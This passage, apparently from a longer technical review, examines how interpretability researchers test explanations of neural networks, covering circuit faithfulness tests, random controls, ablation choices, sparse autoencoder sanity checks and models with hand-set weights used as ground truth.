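The tests covered two circuits built by hand into small models and four discovered by other researchers. In the induction task, the model continues a repeated sequence. In the docstring task, it predicts the next argument name in a description of a Python function. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is later than the first.

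| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some circuits failed the minimality test by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

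A pass is harder to interpret. In the first two tests, a circuit passes if the data show no clear difference or relation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each sentence, not by how much. A circuit that was far too strong on half of the sentences and far too weak on the other half would pass.

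### Beating random circuits

Shi and colleagues also compared each discovered circuit with 100 circuits built from random paths between the model's input and output. All four discovered circuits did well, and the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections.

Beating random sets of connections of the same size is a weak test, because almost any circuit that includes the necessary connections will pass it, however many useless connections it also has. Suppose a task needs 20 particular connections. If a random set includes each of the model's connections with a probability of 5%, the chance that it contains all 20 is $0.05^{20}$, or about 1 in $10^{26}$. If it includes each with a probability of 90%, the chance is still only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits beat much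 larger random circuits but failed all three strict tests.

A study of 75 circuits shows how little we can conclude from this comparison. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and removes those whose ablation hardly changes the output. The task was to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They used five Pythia models and five kinds of input, four of which were limited to words of a certain frequency. For each combination of model and input, they ran the search three times, with new words each time.

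They compared each of the 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. When they removed the circuit, the rest of the model never got the answer right in 69 cases, and in the other six it was right on one of 225 examples. The random sets were easy to beat because the researchers didn't require their connections to join up, and information can't get from the input to the output through unconnected links.

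The 75 circuits also differed greatly from one another. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits found for the same kind of input. Yet across the models, circuits were almost exactly as accurate on data from another run as on their own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017. Each circuit also beat every random set it was compared with, so any of them could be presented as the circuit for the task.

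Circuits for rare and common words overlapped slightly less than circuits for words of similar frequency, but this does not necessarily mean that the model copies them in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this possibility by starting from the connections common to all five kinds of input and adding those found for only one kind. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the kind of input where the search had found the added connections and by 73 points on the others, so the added connections were useful but hardly specific to word frequency.

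The level of detail again made a large difference. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Testing the connections common to all five kinds of input this way raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. By contrast, Miller and colleagues had found that testing single connections gave the higher score for the indirect-object circuit, so no standard correction converts one kind of result into the other.

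Comparing a circuit with one found by another method is a stricter test than comparing it with a random set. Bayat Makou and colleagues also used EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits reached accuracies of only 2% to 15%, while ACDC circuits with the same number of connections reached 88% to 96%. The researchers think EAP-IG did worse because it ranks connections separately and can select ones that do not join up.

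### Removing a circuit can do more damage than removing the whole model

Random controls also exposed a problem with the second half of the circuit test, in which researchers remove the circuit itself. For the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a matched sentence with different key words, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

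A likely explanation is that replacing every activation with its value on the matched sentence makes the model process that sentence normally, so its output is coherent but wrong for the original sentence. Replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two sentences, which may produce a worse output than either sentence would alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

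### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this as follows:

1. Take two different circuits with the same number of components or connections.
2. Ablate the complement of each and compare its output probabilities with the intact model's on 100 prompts. The closer match gets the higher faithfulness score.
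3. On 100 other prompts, count how often each circuit gives the same answer as the intact model. For Greater-Than, count valid answers instead. This is the behavioural yardstick.
4. Record an error if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the yardstick.

They first made the circuits by replacing some parts of published circuits with parts from outside them. The table shows how often the worse of two edited circuits got the better score. The number in brackets is the average difference on the yardstick between the two circuits in those pairs, in percentage points.

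| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the Greater-Than task, replacing with zeros gave slightly worse results than choosing by coin toss. No single type of replacement was worst on every task, since means caused more errors than zeros on the indirect-object task.

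Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four automatic methods, each run 30 times per task. With resample ablation, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Two other ways of comparing the outputs gave similar error rates, so the problem isn't limited to one formula.

Most of these errors were small. The yardstick uses three resampled replacements for each of 100 prompts, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, the smallest possible difference is 1 in 300, or 0.33 points. The median difference in the misranked pairs was 0.67 points, which is two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 pairs differed by 5 points or more. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts could explain many of the others, but not the results for edited Greater-Than circuits with zeros, where the average loss was 25.5 points.

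### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion. Ablating everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, so they no longer compute what they do in the intact model. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a steady signal of 1 from outside the circuit. If zero ablation changes that signal to 0, the component outputs 0 and the circuit looks useless. A cruder circuit that doesn't depend on the signal would get a higher score.

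One could reply that the source of the signal belongs in the circuit. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods test for this and distinguish the components that do the computation from the inputs that only keep it working.

To test their explanation, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits that differed by at least half a point on the yardstick and that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's original signals on some of the excluded connections, the same ones for both circuits, and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and accepted one only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

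This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically a single group with 17 connections. The replaced signals therefore influenced which circuit won, even though the circuits stayed the same.

The result is weaker evidence that the original signals make the score more accurate. With 50 attempts, a search may find some change that reverses almost any close ranking. Checking the change on new prompts rules out a fluke of the first set, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would test it. If restored signals reversed those pairs just as easily, the 96 corrections would show only that the rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues also caution that a restored signal may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

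### The yardstick also uses ablation

A more basic objection is that Geng and colleagues' yardstick also measures behaviour in an altered context. To find out how a circuit behaves alone, they had to replace the rest of the model with something, and they always used resample ablation.

This gives the resampling score an advantage, because it uses the same kind of replacement as the yardstick. If the yardstick had used zeros, the score based on zeros might have made the fewest errors. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% for Greater-Than shows that the two replacements favour different circuits, but not which replacement is right.

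The objection also affects the error rates of 13.2% to 24.4%, because the score and the yardstick both used resample ablation and so shared any distortion. They could still disagree because they used different prompts, and because the score compares all the output probabilities while the yardstick checks only the final answer. Geng and colleagues note that a tiny change in probability can flip the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may leave it the same.

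They defend the measure by pointing out that the published indirect-object circuit agreed with the model on 99% of the test answers, and that ten circuits with a known design scored between 97% and 100%. Agreement also fell as they replaced more of a circuit. For the indirect-object circuit, it was 99% after one replacement and 48% after they had replaced three quarters of the connections.

These checks show that the measure can detect serious damage, but not that it can correctly rank two circuits that differ by a point or less. The published docstring circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers, so either that circuit is poor or the measure is unsuitable for it. Even a circuit that agreed with the model on every answer might produce those answers in a different way, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

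A test on the intact model avoids the problem because it replaces nothing. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They mentioned the right name a second time, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the usual sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The prediction came from the circuit's proposed mechanism and could have turned out wrong. But the researchers admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

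## Features and concepts discovered without labels

Pixels, words and attention heads exist whether or not anyone explains the model, but sparse autoencoder features come from training a second network, and another training run would have produced different ones. A removal test on discovered components therefore has to check both whether the model uses the top-ranked components more than the others in the set and whether the set itself is better than an arbitrary one.

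Comparing the top-ranked direction with random members of the same set tests only the ranking, not the set itself. Suppose a model's output is the length of its activation along one fixed direction, and the activation is a vector of length 1 in that direction, so the output is 1. Someone who knows nothing about the model picks four directions at random, at angles of 10°, 40°, 70° and 85° to the activation. Removing the activation's component along a direction at angle $\theta$ lowers the output by $\cos^2\theta$, so the four drops are 0.97, 0.59, 0.12 and 0.01, with an average of 0.42. Removing the top-ranked direction lowers the output by more than twice the set's average, even though the set was chosen arbitrarily.

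To test the discovered set, a researcher has to draw a random set of directions, rank them with the same method and remove the highest-ranked ones for comparison. Comparing the best discovered component with an average random direction isn't enough. In the example, a discovered direction with a drop of 0.9 would be well above the random average of 0.42 but no better than the best random direction.

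Many experiments control only for the ranking. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared their narrative features with random ones from the same dictionary (the full set of features that an autoencoder has learned). Their result supports their choice of features from the dictionary but doesn't test the dictionary itself. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) also drew its random features from the dictionary under study, using only features that were active on the test data. This restriction is sensible because removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so including inactive features would make the control too easy to beat.

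A random set also needs to be matched for how often its directions are active, because random directions are active far more often than learned features. *SAE-Audit* (2026), an analysis of clinical-trial protocols, notes that about half of all random directions have a positive activation on any given token, since a random direction is as likely to point towards the activation as away from it. The paper compared equal numbers of each, for example 107 autoencoder features with 107 random directions, but that does not equalise how often they are active.

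Counting the features that affect a model can make an autoencoder with a random encoder look better than a trained one. The encoder determines when each feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder holds the features' directions. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features whose estimated effect on the model exceeded a fixed threshold. The trained autoencoder had 328, and a version with random decoder directions had 225. A version with a random encoder had 3,040, about nine times as many as the trained one, because nearly all of its roughly 16,000 features were active.

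### Encoders that have no labels

The control for the ranking is enough when only the scores are computed without labels. The label-free method of Crabbé and van der Schaar is one example. It ranks pixels or time steps by their importance to an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers with no known meaning.

Let $a_i(f_j, x)$ be the importance that an ordinary scoring method gives to input $i$ for the encoder's $j$-th output. Crabbé and van der Schaar weight each output by its own activation and add up the results:

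$$b_i(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, a_i(f_j, x).$$

Many scoring methods are linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the scores for each output. For these methods, $b_i(x)$ equals $a_i(g_x, x)$, where $g_x$ is the inner-product function described at the start of the report, so the researcher can run the scoring method once instead of once per output. If the outputs were class probabilities and one class had nearly all the probability, the formula would reduce to the usual importance scores for that class.

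The removal test makes the standard comparison between removing top-ranked pixels and removing random ones. It measures how far the encoder's output moves, rather than how much performance drops. This distance is $\|f(x) - f(x_M)\|$, where $x_M$ is the input with $M$ pixels replaced by baseline values.

They tested three encoders: one trained to remove noise from handwritten digits, one trained to reconstruct heartbeat recordings, and one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 without using their labels. For all three, the shift rose sharply as the first few top-ranked inputs were removed, and then more slowly. It was significantly larger than when random inputs were removed, and integrated gradients gave the largest shifts.

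The test counts changes in inactive outputs, which the score ignores. Suppose one output is $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, both inputs equal 5, and no other output depends on them. The output is 0, so it has no weight in the sum and both inputs get a score of zero. But setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output to 5 and shifts the representation by 5. A large shift may also occur because the altered input is unfamiliar to the network, as in any test that overwrites pixels, or it may affect outputs that nobody will use later.

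Crabbé and van der Schaar also checked whether adding up the outputs loses useful information. They trained autoencoders designed to make each output track one property of an image, such as a shape's position or size, and computed a heatmap for each output. The heatmaps were hard to interpret, and several often highlighted the same part of the image. If single outputs have no clear meaning, researchers can look for other directions in the same space.

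### Deleting concepts from image models

Several methods find concepts in an image classifier's activations without using labels. They collect the activations for many images or image patches, group them or break them down into recurring parts, and call each resulting direction a concept. People name a concept by looking at the patches that activate it most, which might show wheels or headlights. Each concept also gets an importance score for each class.

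Researchers usually test these explanations by removal, starting with the most important concepts. They can delete a concept in three places:

- In the image, by greying out or repainting the patches that show it.
- In the classifier's weights, by setting the weights associated with it to zero.
- In the activations, by setting the concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilding the activation from the remaining concepts.

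Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that none of these procedures properly measures faithfulness. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others. For example, suppose an activation is the sum of two concepts of length 1 that point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. The activation's component along the first concept's direction is 1.8. Subtracting the first concept leaves 0.8, which comes from the second concept. Removing everything along the first direction would eliminate this remainder but also shrink the second concept to 0.6 of its length.

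Their other objection is distribution shift, because removing a concept may leave an activation unlike any that the classifier produces naturally. Kumar and Ahuja take both objections from earlier research on deleting pixels, and they don't use deletion scores in their own experiments. Their case against these scores is therefore an argument by analogy, and they don't show how often the scores are wrong about a set of concepts.

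### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Their alternative, called SURF, removes nothing. It checks whether the explanation contains enough information to calculate the classifier's output. In the last layer of most image classifiers, the score for class $i$ is a weighted sum of the activations. Ignoring a constant, it is

$$y_i = h \cdot w_i = \alpha_i\,(h \cdot v_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of weights for the class, $\alpha_i$ is its length and $v_i$ its direction. The classifier itself thus has the form of a concept explanation, with one concept $v_i$ of importance $\alpha_i$ per class. SURF applies the same formula to the discovered concepts:

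$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(h),$$

where $c_{i,k}(h)$ is how strongly concept $k$ for class $i$ is present in $h$. It then compares $\hat{y}$ with $y$ over all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The error in the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means that they are identical and 1 means that they do not overlap.

Earlier measures also rebuild the output, but in a more complicated way, by reconstructing the activation from the concepts and then running the classifier's last layer on it. Kumar and Ahuja object that a reader of the explanation can't do this calculation, and that the calculation doesn't use the importance scores.

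To compare the measures, they made three explanations of a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of objects. One used the classifier's real weights as concepts and importances. Another kept these concepts but gave them random importances. In the last, both were random. A good measure should find increasing errors. The table shows the error in the probabilities, averaged over ten runs:

| Explanation | SURF | Measure from ICE | Measure from ConceptSHAP |
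|---|---|---|---|
| Real concepts, real importances | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Real concepts, random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts, random importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

The ConceptSHAP measure gave by far its best score to the random concepts. It trains a network with about a million parameters to reconstruct the activation, which the network can apparently do from random directions. The measure from ICE detected random concepts but not random importances. Only SURF detected both, although its perfect score for the real weights was guaranteed because those weights fit its formula exactly.

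Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders had the smallest error in the rebuilt probabilities, 0.195. The others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932, and two popular methods, CRAFT (0.878) and ConceptSHAP (0.882), did no better than a random explanation. But the output rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts had the same top class as the classifier for 90.6% of images, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. CRAFT's concepts therefore contain information about the predicted class, even though the rebuilt probabilities are badly wrong.

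SURF is not a direct substitute for the removal test because it tests a stronger claim. If a method doubled all its importance scores, the ranking and every deletion result would stay the same, but SURF would measure a large error because the rebuilt scores would also double. That error matters if the importance scores are supposed to add up to the output, but it doesn't show whether the concepts are in the right order. SURF also works only in the last layer, where the rest of the calculation is linear. Researchers who study earlier layers still need some form of removal, and they could use the check with random concepts to test whether their deletion score distinguishes a good set of concepts from an arbitrary one.

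### How to ablate a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the real activation $h$ by an error $e$, and a researcher who ablates a feature has to decide what to do with it. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, the researcher can set $z_j$ to zero and run the model on the reconstruction without $e$, or subtract only the feature's contribution and keep everything else:

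$$h' = h - z_j d_j.$$

Suppose the activation along some direction is 10, and the autoencoder accounts for 9 of it with two features that contribute 5 and 4. Removing the larger feature from the reconstruction leaves 4, a change of 6 from the original activation. Subtracting the same feature from the real activation leaves 5, a change of 5. The extra change of 1 in the reconstruction is the autoencoder's error, and it would appear whichever feature the researcher removed. A researcher who uses the reconstruction should therefore compare the ablated result with the full reconstruction's result, not the intact model's.

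Keeping the error also has a drawback, because $e$ may contain part of the concept that the feature represents, and the ablation leaves that part in place. Reporting the size of the error helps whether the error is kept or dropped. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) first established that its autoencoder explained about 99.4% of the variance in the activations, which ruled out poor reconstruction as the reason for later null results.

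The measured effect of removing a feature can also depend on where in the text it is measured. A feature is usually active on many tokens, and researchers often measure the effect at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, notes that this token depends on the autoencoder, so comparisons between two autoencoders may use different tokens. Even when features from two of Google's published autoencoders had almost identical directions, they were most active on the same token in only 52% to 60% of cases.

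To measure the consequences, Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point with slightly different settings, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. When Noël tested each autoencoder at tokens chosen using that autoencoder alone, 7.6% of the variation in the measured effects on Gemma-2-2B seemed to come from autoencoders giving different results for particular features. When Noël tested all six at the same tokens, the share was indistinguishable from zero. In a smaller model, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another way of choosing the shared tokens.

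A ranking based on activations at one token can also miss features that are active elsewhere in the text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) predicted the effects of ablations from activations at the last token of the text. The predicted effect was often zero or negligible for features whose removal changed the output, almost always because those features were never active on that token.

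### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether standard evaluations can tell a learned dictionary from a partly random one. They trained autoencoders on activations from language models and restricted what some of them could learn:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the features' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each one.
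- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the encoder learns freely, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a **frozen encoder**, random directions determine which activations each feature responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The autoencoders were compared on several measures. The interpretability test used one language model to describe a feature from texts that activate it, and another to predict from that description which of 100 texts would activate the feature. Sparse probing used a single feature to predict a property of a text, such as its topic. Causal editing replaced some feature activations for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there.

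The best restricted autoencoder on each measure came close to the fully trained one: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores don't all come from the same autoencoder. The table shows the results for one common design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Share of variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
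|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

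The conclusion is reasonable, but the results do not show that random features are as good as learned ones. Interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The versions with frozen and soft-frozen decoders still train the encoder, so they don't randomise when features are active. Freezing the encoder does randomise this, and that version did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, and it had the lowest score for sparse probing.

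The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also move far from their random starting points. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting point, so the decoder could not represent it exactly. But a direction that has moved much closer to the true feature may still be useful for editing. The scores are consistent with this. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 when the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, and the fully frozen decoder scored 0.554.

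Causal editing also has a high baseline score. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen decoder trained on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. In that model, and in a later layer of Gemma, causal editing scores barely differed between a working autoencoder and a useless one.

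The remaining differences are not all due to chance. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons for each measure across models, layers and designs. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing, even with only three runs per autoencoder.

Their evaluation does not include a test that removes top-ranked features. Noël made a related comparison by ablating single features from a trained dictionary and from an untrained one with random directions. The typical effect of the rarest tenth of the trained features was 0.68 times that of random features that were active equally often. But rare features tend to have smaller activations, so ablating them changes the model's activations less. When Noël divided each effect by the size of this change, the trained features' effect was 1.69 times that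 of the random features. Both results were statistically significant.

The right figure depends on the claim. The raw effect measures how much removing the feature changes the model's output. The adjusted effect measures how sensitive the output is to the feature's direction, so it is a better test of whether training found a special direction.

Another control trains the autoencoder fully but randomises the language model's weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders trained on such random models often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. A random model has learned nothing, so some features that people can easily describe must come from the structure of the text.

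### Whether another training run finds the same features

Researchers who remove a feature usually want to make a claim about that feature, but a benchmark score describes the whole dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that a dictionary can score well even when few of its features match those learned from more data. They compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. One test ablates the features associated with a class of texts and checks whether this mainly affects that class. Scores on this test were close to the reference after only 5 million tokens, but for one autoencoder of Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched a feature in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

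Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested directly whether removing corresponding features from different training runs has the same effect. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image encoders that represent each patch of an image as a vector. The test works as follows:

1. Train five autoencoders on the same layer, each with a different random seed.
2. Pair the features of each two autoencoders one to one, so that the directions within the pairs agree as closely as possible overall.
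3. Sample 128 features from each autoencoder. Subtract a feature's contribution from every patch, run the later layers and record the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output.
4. Do the same with the feature's partner in another autoencoder and record the change $\delta'$.
5. Add up the differences over 500 new images and calculate

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

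A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, if the partner's effect has the right direction but only half the size, $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and the pair just passes.

Li first ran two sanity checks on altered copies of each autoencoder. In one copy, Li reordered the features and changed the length of each direction, adjusting the activations so that every contribution stayed the same. All 640 pairs passed, as they should. In the other copy, Li kept the directions in place but made each feature activate according to another feature's encoder settings. None of the 640 pairs passed, although the directions within each pair were identical. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also warns that a feature can have the correct direction and still not be active when it should be.

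| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other autoencoders, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

Depth may not be the reason for the low share, because the autoencoders also differed in how many features were active. Those for layer 6 averaged 552 active features per patch, compared with 76 for the smaller autoencoders at layer 11.

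Almost no pairs passed in the controls. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the partner came from an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder. One of 5,120 pairs passed when the partner came from an autoencoder trained on random noise with the same correlations as the real activations. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained autoencoders but swapped the partners among the sampled features.

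These controls are easier to beat than they look. Before the later layers run, the difference between two features' contributions follows the same formula as $\epsilon$ and equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how well their activations agree across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible value is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can't fall to 0.25 unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never agree that closely. A pass rate of zero for the frozen decoder is therefore nearly guaranteed by geometry. It shows that pairs do not pass by accident, but not that the trained features are the right ones.

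The same formula can predict the result with little computation. Li predicted a pass whenever the difference at the edited layer was at most 0.25, and this was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the agreement between directions was wrong for 57 to 86. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the prediction added about 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.08 seconds. But the prediction can't fully replace the test. One pair kept failing on new images, with an output error of 0.451, although the difference at the edited layer was only 0.178.

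A pass shows that two training runs found features with nearly the same effect, but the effect may be unimportant. Because $\epsilon$ is relative to the size of the effect, two tiny effects can agree as well as two large ones. A researcher still has to measure how much removing the feature changes the model's performance. The five autoencoders in each setting also learned from the same 4,000 images, so a feature may recur because of patterns in the images rather than anything the encoder learned. Repeating the test on an encoder with random weights would help separate these explanations. If just as many pairs passed there, agreement between training runs would be weak evidence that the features reflect what the trained encoder learned.

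## Testing the test on models whose answer is known

When two removal tests disagree about an explanation, a researcher can check both on a model whose correct explanation is known, since a third removal test can't show which is right. The researcher builds the model, uses each test to score the correct explanation alongside some incorrect ones, and sees whether the correct one comes first. Hooker and colleagues did this on a small scale with their 16 generated features.

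### Planting a cue that the model must use

Adding a cue to the data doesn't force a model to use it. If every X-ray of a cancer patient had a watermark, a model could learn the watermark, the signs of cancer or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the original content useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
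2. Keep each photograph's label with probability $r$, and otherwise swap it for the other label.
3. Alter the photographs that now have a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the rest alone.
4. Train a classifier, and keep it only if its accuracy is too high to reach without the cue.

A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, such a classifier can only guess, and its chance of labelling at least 95% of 200 test photographs correctly is less than 1 in $10^{43}$. A classifier that reaches that accuracy must therefore be using the cue.

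Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers with five kinds of cue, including watermarks, blur and changes in brightness. About 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct explanation of these classifiers would give almost all of its score to the region where the cue can appear, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. The best method was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. It gave an average of 69% of its score to regions that covered 40% of the image.

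They did the same with beer reviews, changing every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in one randomly chosen class and to "a" in the other. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. These words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their share.

Zhou and colleagues criticised removal tests too, for overlooking redundant inputs and for relying on retrained models, but by argument rather than experiment.

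Their classifiers could also be used to test removal. A good removal test should score a ranking that starts with the watermark higher than one that starts with the bird. However, this would only work on photographs with a watermark. On the others, the classifier relies on the watermark's absence, and painting the empty corner grey doesn't add a watermark. The output would probably stay the same, so a correct explanation would fail the test. Zhou and colleagues noticed a similar problem with explanation methods, which often detected a watermark better than its absence.

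The ground truth also doesn't identify which pixels the classifier uses, because random labels guarantee only that it uses something in the altered region. If $r$ is above 0.5, the birds become informative again and there is no longer a single right answer. For a perfect classifier under Shapley values, the cue's share then only has to be at least $1.5 - r$, so with $r = 0.8$ any share from 0.7 upwards would be acceptable.

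### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that a model can ignore some of the features planted in its training data. They trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had one object in the centre and another near the edge, and both objects differed between the classes. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the objects at the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central objects. An explanation that highlighted both objects would have matched the design of the data but been wrong about the network. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also warns that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses the intended feature.

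Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their basic building block checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if not. Subtracting $I_{>N}(x)$ from $I_{>N-1}(x)$ gives 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, can recognise an exact colour, and later layers count the pixels of each colour.

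The network has to name the most common colour among four patches on a nearly black background. Every pixel of that colour counts for the answer, every pixel of the other three colours counts against it, and the background doesn't matter.

Because trained networks can react unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues also built a version with this flaw. Any colour the network wasn't designed for switches on extra channels, which are randomly connected to the part that does the counting. In their removal tests, they used pure black as the filler, which is one of these colours even though it looks almost the same as the background.

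They ranked eight explanation methods by how well each matched the ground truth, and again by three tests that alter pixels. One of these tests, Sensitivity-N, overwrites random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' scores. The table shows the reported rank correlations between the tests' rankings and the ground-truth ranking.

| Test | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours | Network that ignores them |
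|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The figures for the disturbed network may be too high. The rankings they are based on, listed in the paper's appendix, give correlations of −0.19 for deletion, −0.36 for insertion and 0.02 for Sensitivity-N. By either set of numbers, the tests did worse when the filler disturbed the network, but how much worse is uncertain.

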